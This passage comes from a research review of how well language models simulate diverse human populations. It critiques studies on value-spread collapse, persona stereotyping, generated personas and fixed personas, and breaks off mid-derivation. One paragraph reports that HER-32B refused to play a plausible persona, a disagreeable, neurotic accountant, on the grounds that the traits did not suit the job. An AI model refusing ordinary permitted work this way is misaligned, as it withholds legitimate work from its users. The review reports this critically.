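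They then used GPV, the tool that scores values from text, to measure the values expressed in the agents' behaviour. The table shows the standard deviation among the agents as a percentage of the standard deviation among the people.

| Value | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Direction | 71 | 107 | 86 | 73 | 70 |
| Stimulation | 70 | 39 | 27 | 26 | 19 |
| Hedonism | 33 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 15 |
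| Achievement | 139 | 85 | 65 | 19 | 24 |
| Power | 41 | 37 | 26 | 22 | 9 |
| Security | 219 | 173 | 148 | 154 | 125 |
| Conformity | 152 | 145 | 143 | 130 | 126 |
| Tradition | 132 | 136 | 120 | 115 | 115 |
| Benevolence | 87 | 16 | 5 | 38 | 1 |
| Universalism | 128 | 3 | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| **Average** | **107** | **76** | **65** | **59** | **51** |

All ten values vary less among the agents after eight rounds of reasoning than without reasoning, although the difference for Self-Direction is less than one percentage point. After eight rounds, the spread averages 51% of the human figure, but that average describes none of the values well. Security, Conformity and Tradition, the three conservation values on Schwartz's circle, still vary more among the agents than among people. The other seven average 20% of the human figure, down from 81% without reasoning.

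The most striking case is Benevolence, where agents kept 87% of the human spread without reasoning, 16% after one round of reasoning, and about 1% after eight. By then, a generous reviewer and a cold one had practically the same measured Benevolence. Each agent's prompt contained its own person's scores, so the model had information about how these people differ.

As with the role-play agents, the average makes the initial match look better than it was. At zero rounds the average was 107%, but the typical value was 47 percentage points above or below the human figure. After eight rounds the typical distance was 62 points. Reasoning therefore made the match worse, but by much less than the drop in the average from 107% to 51% suggests. For Security, where the agents started with more than twice the human spread, reasoning improved the match.

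### How well the tables support the claims

Zhang and colleagues describe the decrease in spread across dimensions as monotonic, but in the table only Stimulation, Power and Conformity fall at every step. Of the 40 steps, 32 are decreases and eight are increases. Some of the increases are trivial, but Benevolence rises from 5% to 38% between two and four rounds and then falls to 1%.

They report no confidence intervals for these figures and no repeated runs. With about 1,560 agents and roughly bell-shaped scores, sampling error in a standard deviation would be only about 2%, too small to produce a swing like the one in Benevolence, but a few outlying agents could produce one. If all the agents had the same score except for 14 that lay four human standard deviations away, the standard deviation would be about 38% of the human figure. Running the loop again with new random draws would show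 whether this happened. The general decline is too large and too widespread to dismiss as chance, but the exact order of the values after eight rounds is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

If the reported figures are standard deviations, the average ratio of the variances fell from 144% to 51%. If they are variances, as the paper's main table labels them, it fell from 107% to 51%. Either way, the spread shrank by at least half. The figures combine three sources of data, so they don't show whether the agents became more uniform in their reviews, their comments or their choice of places. The Yelp reviews also became closer in length to human reviews between zero and four rounds, which changed the amount of text behind each score and may have slightly altered the measured spread.

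The evidence for value polarisation is weaker. Zhang and colleagues write that the averages shifted towards the extremes, "approaching -1 or +1". By their measure, the average value score of agents that did no reasoning was 0.007 further from neutral than the human average. The gap was 0.058 after one round of reasoning, 0.084 after two, 0.079 after four and 0.091 after eight. These are modest shifts on a scale from -1 to +1. The largest for any single value was 0.24, for Conformity after two rounds. Tradition ended up slightly less extreme among the agents than among people.

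The tables give differences from the human averages but not the averages themselves. If people averaged 0.85 on Benevolence, a shift of 0.11 would put the agents at 0.96, and the paper's wording would be fair for that value. Scores that close to the top of the scale have little room to differ, which could also help explain why the spread vanished. If people averaged 0.3, the agents would all score near 0.4, which is uniform but not extreme.

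Zhang and colleagues also say that the agents' positions became "increasingly binary". A population split between strong supporters and strong opponents of a value would have a very large spread, so this description cannot apply to the values whose spread collapsed. It might apply to the conservation values. If some people's profiles support Tradition and others' oppose it, a model that picks the action that best fits each profile could push the two groups apart. That would explain why the spread remains wide, but not why it declines from round to round.

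Reasoning reduced the agents' variety without consistently improving their accuracy. With two rounds of reasoning, the agents guessed the star rating of a Yelp review correctly 43% of the time, up from 36% with none. On Reddit, they matched the person's attitude 31% of the time, down from 38%. They named the next type of place correctly 2% of the time, down from 4%. Four rounds gave almost the same results as two.

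### Why choosing the best-scoring action narrows behaviour

Much of the narrowing could come from the selection step alone. Suppose that the model's drafts differ in how strongly they express a value, that these strengths follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scorer always prefers the strongest draft. The draft it keeps can be weaker than some level $x$ only if all $n$ drafts are weaker than $x$, so

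$$\Pr(\text{kept draft}\le x)=\Phi(x)^n,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single draft is weaker than $x$. A single draft falls below the average half the time. The best of three does so one time in eight, and the best of 17 about once in 131,000. Selection removes the weak drafts and leaves the strong ones, so the results lie closer together and their mean rises.

| Rounds | Drafts | Standard deviation of the kept draft | Mean of the kept draft | Average spread in CVABench (zero rounds = 1) |
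|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.67 | 1.16 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.60 | 1.49 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 17 | 0.54 | 1.79 | 0.47 |

The third and fourth columns are an illustration, not a model fitted to the data. The standard deviations in the third column, like the figures in the last column, fall most in the first round and less afterwards, but the resemblance is partly luck. The last column averages values that behaved very differently, from Self-Direction, which hardly changed, to Benevolence, which nearly disappeared. The calculation also assumes that the drafts are independent and that the scorer always gives the same draft the same score, and these assumptions may not hold for a language model.

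The illustration also treats every agent as drawing from the same pool of drafts. If each agent's drafts instead centred on its own person's level, selection would raise everyone by the same amount. It would reduce random variation but preserve the differences between people, which matter most in a simulated population. If these stable differences and randomness in the drafts each accounted for half the population's variance, selecting the best of 17 drafts would lower the standard deviation only to 0.80.

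Six of the ten values lost more spread than even the version without stable differences allows. The limits of the scale may explain some of this. If drafts' scores were spread evenly between the lowest and highest possible, the best of 17 would have only 18% of the original standard deviation, because the winning scores would cluster just below the maximum. The spread in Achievement fell by about that much, and in Stimulation and Power by slightly less. It fell much further in Benevolence and Universalism, so something else must have made the agents alike on those two values.

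A likely explanation is the way the scorer judges drafts. Suppose one reviewer has a Stimulation score of 0.2 and another has 0.6. If the scorer rates how well each draft satisfies a liking for excitement, the most excited draft wins for both. If it instead rates how closely each draft matches the degree of excitement specified in the profile, a mild draft wins for the first reviewer and a livelier one for the second, and additional drafts would bring each agent closer to its own person. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as an evaluation of "value satisfaction", which suggests the first method, but they don't print the scorer's prompt, so this remains a guess. It fits their introductory example of a gym-goer, whose choice was barely affected by moderate differences in Hedonism.

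Their explanation is that pretraining and alignment (the part of post-training that fits a model to human preferences) have left the model with a distorted picture of people, so when it reasons about a person's values, it acts on a caricature instead of the real profile. The experiment does not isolate this cause. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) is more cautious about a similar loss of variance in survey answers, calling alignment a plausible but not established mechanism. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) goes further and argues that a model that maximises its chance of predicting a person's opinion will give homogeneous answers even if its knowledge of opinions is unbiased.

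Bias and selection can also work together. A biased scorer determines which kind of draft wins, and repeated selection makes that kind common to everyone. To test whether selection causes the loss of spread, the model could write the same 17 drafts but keep one at random. If the spread stayed at its zero-round level, selection would be responsible. If it still collapsed, the drafts themselves must have become more alike. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test. Their proposed remedy, the Context-Value-Action agent, also keeps the best-scoring of several candidates, but its scorer is trained on human behaviour, and its average spread is within about 1% of the human one. This suggests that selection does no harm when the scorer favours human-like behaviour, although that agent also uses a different model with additional training.

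### Ordinary chain-of-thought

Most researchers who add reasoning to a simulated respondent use a simpler method than this loop. In chain-of-thought prompting, they ask the model to write out its considerations and then give one answer. Newer models have a built-in reasoning mode, which a user can switch on or set to a level of effort. Neither method requires the model to write several complete actions and keep the one that best satisfies a value, so the CVABench result may not apply to either.

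*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no effect from chain-of-thought when GPT-4o-mini, the model Zhang and colleagues used, answered survey questions about gender, politics and religion as different people would. Accuracy stayed at 40% on gender and 41% on politics, and the answers were about as diverse with chain-of-thought as without it. If thinking about a person were enough to produce a caricature, one would expect at least some loss of accuracy or diversity. However, the exaggeration may come from reasoning about a numerical value profile, which these prompts did not ask the model to do.

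Moon and colleagues found that reasoning made models' answers less like human answers. In their study of instant-noodle purchases, ten models either answered directly or first wrote a reasoning trace, which was either free-form or had a prescribed structure. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers was 0.264 without a trace, 0.286 with a free-form one and 0.290 with a structured one. They suggest that a trace commits the model to one justification and so narrows the range of its final answers.

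That explanation is plausible, but divergence alone cannot confirm it, and they do not report the spread separately for the three settings. The correlation between human and simulated responses across the 12 promotions also fell, from 0.759 to 0.722 and then 0.692, so reasoning changed which promotions worked as well as how much the answers varied. Nearly all of the added divergence came with the free trace. The prescribed structure added only 0.004, which is weak support for the claim that more rigid reasoning causes more collapse.

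Giving the persona as a structured list instead of a prose description lowered the divergence by 0.046, nearly twice as much as the structured trace raised it. Moon and colleagues nonetheless call the trace's effect the largest among the prompt features they varied. Their human sample was also small and narrow, with 52 Koreans in their twenties.

Larger tests show little effect in either direction. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers, covering subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and tests how well 45 models predict each group's answers. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one no better than assuming that all options are equally common scores 0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model, scored 40.8 without extended thinking and 39.5 with it, while more reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini by about one point. These models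 stated the percentages for a whole group at once, for example that 30% would choose A and 70% B. A model can reason to a single conclusion and still report a divided population in this format, so the test cannot detect the narrowing that occurs when a model reasons separately as each member.

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questionnaire items about work as those employees. Raising reasoning effort from minimal to high made the answers less like the human ones in three of six recent models and more like them in the other three. The similarity score combines six properties, including the distribution of the answers and the correlations between them, so it can change without a change in the spread of answers.

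They also found that the synthetic respondents used too little of the answer scale. Answers within a single questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people. This uniformity differs from the kind in CVABench because it is measured within each respondent's answers. A respondent who ticks "agree" for every item has a standard deviation of zero, even if other respondents answer very differently.

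Other comparisons report only how closely the simulated answers match the real ones. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) finds that reasoning does not consistently improve the match for subgroups of the population and sometimes worsens it. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, Pew Research Center obtained similar match rates with low, medium and high reasoning effort. *OmniSimulator* (2026) tests several of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on predicting users' behaviour, with thinking mode on and off. Thinking mode brought small and inconsistent gains, and some models did worse with it. The reasoning traces often contained generic justifications or shallow guesses instead of an attempt to work out the particular user's state of mind.

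Reasoning can help when developers train a simulator to use it. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model that had stopped reasoning after reinforcement learning (training by reward) answered a test called MISTAKES in one word and scored 36. A version that also learned from examples of people's thoughts wrote a median of 583 words before answering and scored 63. The original model, which also reasoned at length, had scored 60.7, so most of the gain restored an ability that the one-word model had lost. These results don't show whether the simulated users differed from one another as much as real users do. Xiao and colleagues address that question more directly in their work on personas, in which they ran Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off.

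In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) shows that reasoning can increase variety in negotiations as well as reduce it. Five agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority would decide any unresolved issues. On each turn, an agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-proposal or leave. In a scenario about rationing electricity, DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning switched on made varied moves. Its agents softened their positions in 93% of the runs, and all 15 runs followed different paths. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort made a counter-proposal on all 225 turns in each of the three scenarios.

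With reasoning on, both models and Google's Gemini 3.1 failed to reach agreement in all 135 of their combined runs. The results were almost identical without reasoning. Andric did not test human negotiators under these rules, and holding out for the authority's decision could be sensible in some cases. But simple scripted agents that conceded more as time ran out reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs of one scenario, so agreement was possible under the rules. Measuring only the variety of DeepSeek's moves would have missed that every negotiation ended the same way.

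What the agents wrote mattered more than whether they reasoned. When Andric had them keep private notes on each side's concessions and the issues still open, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement, and 136 of those were compromises. Free-form private thinking, tested with Gemini in one scenario, produced no agreements. The notes did not make the simulation realistic, because several models went from almost always failing to agree to almost always compromising. As in CVABench, a particular thinking procedure pushed most of the agents towards the same result.

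## How a persona becomes a stereotype

A persona can lose most of its detail even when the model does no explicit reasoning. Xiao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B take their personality test as each of the 1,144 personas, once with its thinking mode on and once with it off. In both modes, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the assigned traits, and its Coverage of human personality was 0.64. Switching thinking off made the answers slightly more varied, which agrees with the CVABench result, but the change was tiny compared with the gap between the model and people. Xiao and colleagues infer that the loss of detail comes from the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A test of one model is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but it is a good reason to examine how models use the persona itself.

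### What survives of 26 attributes

Each persona in the experiment was a list of 26 attributes, such as age, country, income, occupation, political ideology, hobbies and medical history. The list also set the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to low, neutral or high. Xiao and colleagues sampled 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant. They deliberately kept unusual but possible personas, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant.

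Four of the eight models were general-purpose assistants and four had extra training for role-play. While playing each persona, a model rated 44 statements about its personality from 1 to 5, judged 131 moral dilemmas on a similar scale, and introduced itself three times. Only the personality test had human results for comparison, from the 2,058 Americans. In the table, "fidelity" is the rank correlation between assigned and measured traits, and "high–low gap" is Cohen's $d$ between personas with a high and a low level of a trait, averaged over the five traits.

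| Respondents | Coverage | Dimensionality | Effective options (personality) | Fidelity | High–low gap ($d$) | Effective options (moral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 | 1.83 |
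| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.64 | 6.0 | 3.32 | 0.94 | 12.2 | 2.01 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 | 4.27 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 4.6 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 | 1.95 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 | 3.21 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 2.86 |

Apart from MiniMax-M2-Her, whose variety was mostly noise, the models' answers varied in 4.6 to 7.3 independent directions, against 14.4 for people. The models may have based every answer on the persona's five trait levels and ignored the other 21 attributes, which would produce about five directions. Xiao and colleagues do not test this explanation. They do show that increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised Coverage and dimensionality only slightly, leaving both well below the human values.

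The self-introductions suggest which persona attributes appear when a model writes freely. On average across the eight models, keyword matching found the persona's gender in 89% of introductions, country in 86%, politics in 57%, age in 30% and social class in 23%. It found class in no more than 42% of any model's introductions.

The gender figure may be badly inflated, however. The keywords include "he" for a man and "her" for a woman, each followed by a space, which suggests that the program searches for strings instead of whole words. If so, it counts "the" as a sign of a man and "other" as a sign of a woman. For non-binary personas it counts "they" and "their", which appear in most long texts. The class figure could be too low, because a persona may reveal class through a job or a neighbourhood without using any of the keywords.

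HER-32B sometimes refused to play a persona at all. It rejected an accountant partly because "no education" conflicted with the profession, which is reasonable, but also because high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit a stable accounting career. Accountants with those traits exist, and leaving them out makes a simulated population less varied even before it answers any questions.

The study tested no proprietary frontier models, so it cannot show how the strongest current systems behave, and no base models, so it cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training. The personas also came from many countries, while the human sample was American. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide sample would be even harder to cover, which would make their estimate conservative. That is reasonable for nationality, but random combinations of high and low traits may not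 resemble the combinations found in Americans. Even a model that played every persona perfectly might therefore miss some regions that the human answers cover. For a separate plot, Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the profiles of the same 2,058 participants, and its answers still formed separate clusters, while the human answers spread out evenly. The plotting method, t-SNE, reduces 44 dimensions to two and can exaggerate clusters, but the plot still suggests that mismatched personas are not the whole explanation.

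### Flattening and caricature

A persona can turn into a stereotype through flattening, in which the members of a group become too alike, or through caricature, in which groups become too different from each other. To illustrate the difference, suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a five-point scale.

| Population (invented) | Group averages | Standard deviation within each group | Cohen's $d$ | Total variance |
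|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.6 and 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.16 |
| Flattened | 2.6 and 3.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Caricatured | 1.5 and 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| Both | 2.0 and 4.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.16 |

Flattening lowers the total variance and caricature raises it, so a population with both faults can match the human total exactly. Qwen3-32B's personality answers look like the last row. Across the whole population, the model used the answer scale nearly as fully as people do, with 3.23 effective options against 3.69. Yet the average scores of its high and low personas differed by 13.7 standard deviations. Trait scores run from 1 to 5, so those averages can be at most 4 points apart, and the standard deviation within the groups must be below 0.3. Nearly all the variation was therefore between personas with different labels.

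Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with the usual, much smaller differences between human groups. This comparison is unfair because assigning high or low extraversion in a prompt should produce a much larger difference than one would expect between, say, two nationalities. A better reference would be the difference between people who themselves score high and low. On a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the top and bottom thirds of people differ by a $d$ of about 4.1, and the top and bottom tenths by about 8.5. The gaps of Qwen3-4B (4.2) and CoSER-Llama-8B (4.1) are therefore unremarkable, and those of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B would be realistic if "high" meant the top tenth. Only the three largest models with high fidelity, at 9.6 to 13.7, exaggerated even by this more generous standard.

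The study's central finding is that the models most faithful to their personas also exaggerate most, since every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap above 6. This is partly a mathematical result of measuring fidelity by rank correlation. If scores within each trait level are bell-shaped and the three levels are equally common and evenly spaced, the correlation can pass 0.9 only when the high and low groups are nearly five standard deviations apart. Selecting models for this kind of fidelity therefore favours widely separated groups, whether or not real people differ that much. Low fidelity does not solve the problem either. MiniMax-M2-Her had a gap of just 1.1, but its personas barely followed their instructions and almost none resembled a real person.

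Role-play training made the populations less like human ones. Training Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters to produce CoSER-Llama-8B cut Coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, and the resulting model gave the neutral answer 83.7% of the time. The gap between high and low personas narrowed from 7.8 to 4.1, but fidelity also dropped. Xiao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B in a similar way, which reduced its Coverage from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which started from the same model and also went through reinforcement learning, reached only 0.38. Its answers varied in more directions than those of Qwen3-32B (6.8 against 5.1), so the further training added variety that people don't show. All three role-play models had already been through general post-training, so these results concern the effect of further training on top of it.

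On the moral dilemmas, most models flattened their personas without caricaturing them. Qwen3-4B gave the same answer under all 1,144 personas on 17 of the 131 dilemmas. Political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variance across the models, close to the average of about 0.26% that chance alone would produce with four political categories and 1,144 personas. This counts against the idea that language models always sort people into political camps.

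The prompt may have caused some of this. It told the model to judge each dilemma as "an impartial, third-person observer", which is poorly suited to testing whether conservatives and liberals judge differently. Without human answers to the same dilemmas, nobody can say how much politics should have mattered. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most uniform model on the personality test, used 4.27 effective options here. Xiao and colleagues count that as diversity, but random guessing would also produce answers that are spread almost evenly over five options and unrelated to politics.

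### Groups as outsiders see them

Exaggeration also shows in what personas talk about. In *CoMPosT*, an early attempt to measure it, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) asked GPT-4 to write as various people about everyday subjects. When the subject was computers and electronics, a simulated "person" wrote about the topic, while a simulated non-binary person wrote about issues of identity, although we would expect a real non-binary programmer to write about computers.

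Their method requires a caricature to be both recognisable and exaggerated. For each persona $p$ and topic $t$, GPT-4 wrote 100 texts with both in the prompt, and further sets with only the topic or only the persona. A classifier first tried to tell the texts with the persona from those without it. Cheng and colleagues then collected the words that distinguish the persona-only texts from the topic-only texts, and used them to define a direction $V$ from topic to persona in a space that represents the meaning of text. The exaggeration score is

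$$\frac{\cos(S_{p,t},V)-\cos(S_{t},V)}{\cos(S_{p},V)-\cos(S_{t},V)},$$

where each cosine measures how closely a set of texts $S$ points in that direction. A score of 0 means that the persona writes about the topic as an unspecified person would. A score of 1 means that it writes as though nobody had mentioned a topic.

In simulated forum posts, non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest exaggeration scores. General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, presumably because they provide less material for a post. The score compares GPT-4's outputs only with each other, so it cannot show whether real members of a group mention their identity as often. It also misses stereotypes that have little to do with the words in the persona-only texts. For example, the simulated women scored low, even though one post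 described a woman's delight with her new vacuum cleaner.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared models' answers with those of 3,200 human participants. They studied 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, wrote 100 answers to each question for each identity. This design can test whether a model simulating a blind person answers like blind people or like sighted people imagining a blind person.

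People seldom mention their identity when they write about something else. A blind woman complaining about taxes online is unlikely to say that she is blind, so a model cannot connect her opinions with blindness. The words "blind person" occur mainly in text about blind people, much of it by sighted authors. A prompt containing those words therefore probably leads the model to imitate what outsiders write. For example, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

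The results support this for some groups. Wang and colleagues used six measures of similarity on each of four models, which gives 24 comparisons per group. When asked what life is like for the group, the simulated White person was significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons, the person with impaired vision in 18 and the non-binary person in 16. These comparisons reuse the same answers, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it sounds. On political questions, the White persona mostly did not show this effect, but the models also portrayed Generation Z and women as outsiders would. Wang and colleagues found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message is offensive.

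Authors do sign their texts, so names offer a further test of the explanation. Replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually moved the answers of Black personas closer to those of Black participants, as the explanation predicts. Names did not reliably improve the answers of White personas, and even the improved answers did not fully match those of participants.

For nearly every group, all four models also gave less varied answers than real people did. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five categories of opinion. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. However, the prompts specified only one identity, such as "a woman living in America". A hundred real women differ in their jobs, politics, health and family, but the prompt included none of these details, so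 all the variety in the model's answers had to come from random sampling.

### Does a richer persona help?

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing each person more fully makes personas more distinct inside the model. The researchers gave several models personas with an age and a gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. For each persona, they averaged the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes while producing text) over a set of questions about tastes and opinions. If more detail made the personas more distinct, the average distance between them should have grown.

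| Model | Distance with age and gender | Distance with all five attributes | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen-72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

The distance shrank in every model, an effect Bhattacharyya and colleagues call persona manifold collapse. Length does not explain it, because lengthening the description of the same attributes from 15 tokens to about 2,050 barely changed the distance in Qwen-72B (from 14.6 to 15.4). They conclude that attributes interfere with one another, and that alignment worsens the collapse, since post-trained models lose a larger percentage of the distance.

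The table supports a different reading of the last point. With all five attributes, post-trained models keep their personas about as far apart as base models do, and slightly further apart in two of the three pairs. They lose more distance as attributes are added because they start with a much larger distance between, for example, a young man and an old woman. Post-training may have exaggerated age and gender differences, and the added details may have diluted the exaggeration. Without human data, a smaller distance between hidden states could be either a loss of diversity or a correction of that exaggeration.

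Bhattacharyya and colleagues picked pairs of human subgroups that disagree strongly about political questions, moral dilemmas or the look of websites, and tested whether simulated versions of those subgroups disagreed more where the humans did. The correlations were poor, ranging from −0.37 to 0.30. However, selecting only pairs that disagree strongly makes a high correlation hard to achieve, because it leaves little variation to predict. Subgroups defined by up to four attributes may also be small, so some of the largest disagreements could be due to sampling error.

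In a commercial test, agents given only an age and a gender predicted with 70% accuracy whether marketing emails would get many clicks. Agents given detailed customer profiles were 59% accurate. For brands' social media posts, the two groups averaged 62% and 53%. A GPT model without personas scored about 50% on both tasks. The simple personas clearly did better, but accuracy in predicting the average reaction does not measure diversity. The detailed personas also described a brand's ideal customers, who may differ from the people who clicked.

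Information about a person can still be useful. The interview transcripts that made Park and colleagues' digital twins accurate recorded what real people had said, including details no one could have guessed from age or income. GPT-5.2 generated the customer profiles, however, so their details came from the model's representation of a typical customer.

### When a model writes the personas

Census data give a researcher realistic combinations of age, sex, race and state, but not hobbies or political opinions, so the researcher may want a language model to fill in the rest. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated about a million personas with six open models to find out what this does to a population. The simplest personas contained only the census attributes. In the second tier, a model also chose attributes such as income and occupation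 from fixed categories. In the third, it added subjective attributes, including political affiliation, in its own words. In the richest tier, the model wrote a free-form description of a person with the given census attributes.

A model then voted as each persona in the 2024 US presidential election. The more of the persona a model had written, the further left the results moved. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the Democratic candidate won every state with the most detailed personas. The personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, although the models had probably seen those results in training. It also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another voted.

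When a model fills in a persona, its guesses are treated as facts in the next prompt. If it tends to make people thoughtful and fond of nature, a simulated electorate will contain too many such people, and even a perfect simulator would then produce the wrong result. Li and colleagues found that the descriptions became more positive and more subjective as the models added detail. On other questions, the more detailed personas increasingly preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheap one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so this drift is not necessarily an error, and the election results are a firmer test.

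Personas built only from census attributes can also become stereotypes. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) reports forecasts of the 2024 election in nine states. Personas with basic census attributes predicted the right winner in eight states, and personas with added attributes in only five. But in California, 98.2% of the basic personas voted Democratic and none voted Republican, whereas the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. Scoring only the winner would count this forecast as a success.

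### One persona in every situation

So far this report has discussed missing variety between people, but a fixed persona can also make a single person too uniform. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) imagine a city that tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. With a persona that includes "distrusts authorities", every version of the warning will seem to fail, and without that trait, every version will seem to work.

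One study compared simulated people with 1,667 Reddit users, each of whom had written three posts in different communities. An earlier project had scored every post for personality traits. After a correction for the small number of posts, stable differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in the Big Five traits, and the rest was variation within the same person. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated those traits while playing each user in each community. Differences between the simulated people accounted for 91% of the variation with a fixed persona, and 80% when the prompt also mentioned the community.

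This contrast overstates the difference between people and simulations. A single Reddit post is a poor measure of anyone's personality, and errors in scoring it count as variation within the person. The correction removes chance differences between people that come from having only three posts each, but it doesn't make the individual scores more accurate. The model produces a rating directly from a description of the user's values and dispositions, which leaves little room for such noise. The figure of 80 to 91% is therefore almost certainly too high, but the correct one is probably well above 1%, because psychologists find that trait-related behaviour varies more within people than between them.

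Harry and Feng also offer a proof that richer fixed personas cannot solve part of the problem. They divide a person's reaction to a situation into what similar people would share and a remainder, $\Delta$, that is peculiar to that person. A fixed-persona model sees only the persona and the situation. If neither carries any information about $\Delta$, the model's output cannot correlate with it, however capable the model is. For small leaks of information, $\epsilon_1$ through the persona and $\epsilon_2$ through the choice of situation, they prove that the covariance between the model's person-specific reaction and the real one is at most

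$$4M^2\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2}{2}},$$

where $M$ is the largest size either reaction can have.

The proof is sound, but its result follows largely from its assumption, since a persona that contains no information about how someone differs from similar people can't reproduce that difference. The bound is also loose. Once the two leaks add up to about 0.18 bits (a fair coin toss carries 1 bit), it exceeds $M^2$, the largest possible covariance, and rules nothing out. A short demographic profile may well satisfy the assumption, but a long interview or a history of someone's behaviour in many situations may easily leak more than 0.18 bits.

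As an alternative to a fixed persona, Harry and Feng had a program choose an identity for the model to act out in each situation. The share of variation due to differences between people fell to an average of 29%, much closer to the Reddit data. The match was nearly exact for extraversion, but the share stayed between 49% and 59% for agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The simulated reactions also did not become more like those of the particular user. Their correlation with the person-specific part of the real data was 0.004, compared with 0.026 for the fixed persona, though the test could not reliably distinguish values this small.

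A second test shows how directly a fixed persona can determine an answer. In a published survey, 829 Black American adults each rated one of four advertisements for a clinical trial. When Haiku played such respondents, its average rating of an advertisement's appeal was close to 2 for personas who distrusted the healthcare system, 3 for neutral ones and 4 for those who trusted it, whichever advertisement they saw. Harry and Feng examined six published findings on how trust changes people's reactions to one of the advertisements, and the personas matched the direction of the effect in five. Adding one sentence about the advertisement's theme reduced the matches to none, so the earlier agreement was probably an accident of wording.

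These over-consistent personas seem to contradict the findings of Kovač and colleagues, whose simulated characters changed their values too much after a short chat about chess or grammar. The prompts probably explain the difference. Haiku received a written statement of each person's dispositions and could turn it directly into a rating, while Kovač's models had to infer what a character from Tolkien would value. But even a stated opinion weakens in conversation. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) paired agents with opposite views on subjects such as taxes and immigration, in some cases after telling them which side to take. The agents seldom ended in open disagreement, and most of their conversations finished near neutral.

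## Why giving each person the likeliest answer removes variety

Even a model without stereotypes would produce too uniform a population if it gave every persona the most likely answer. Suppose a model predicted exactly how often people with a given profile choose each answer to a question. The most likely answer is the same for everyone with that profile, so the simulated people would all give it, even when the real people disagree.

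### What a profile leaves unexplained

The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, gives the size of the loss. If $Y$ is a person's answer and $X$ is the information in that person's profile, then

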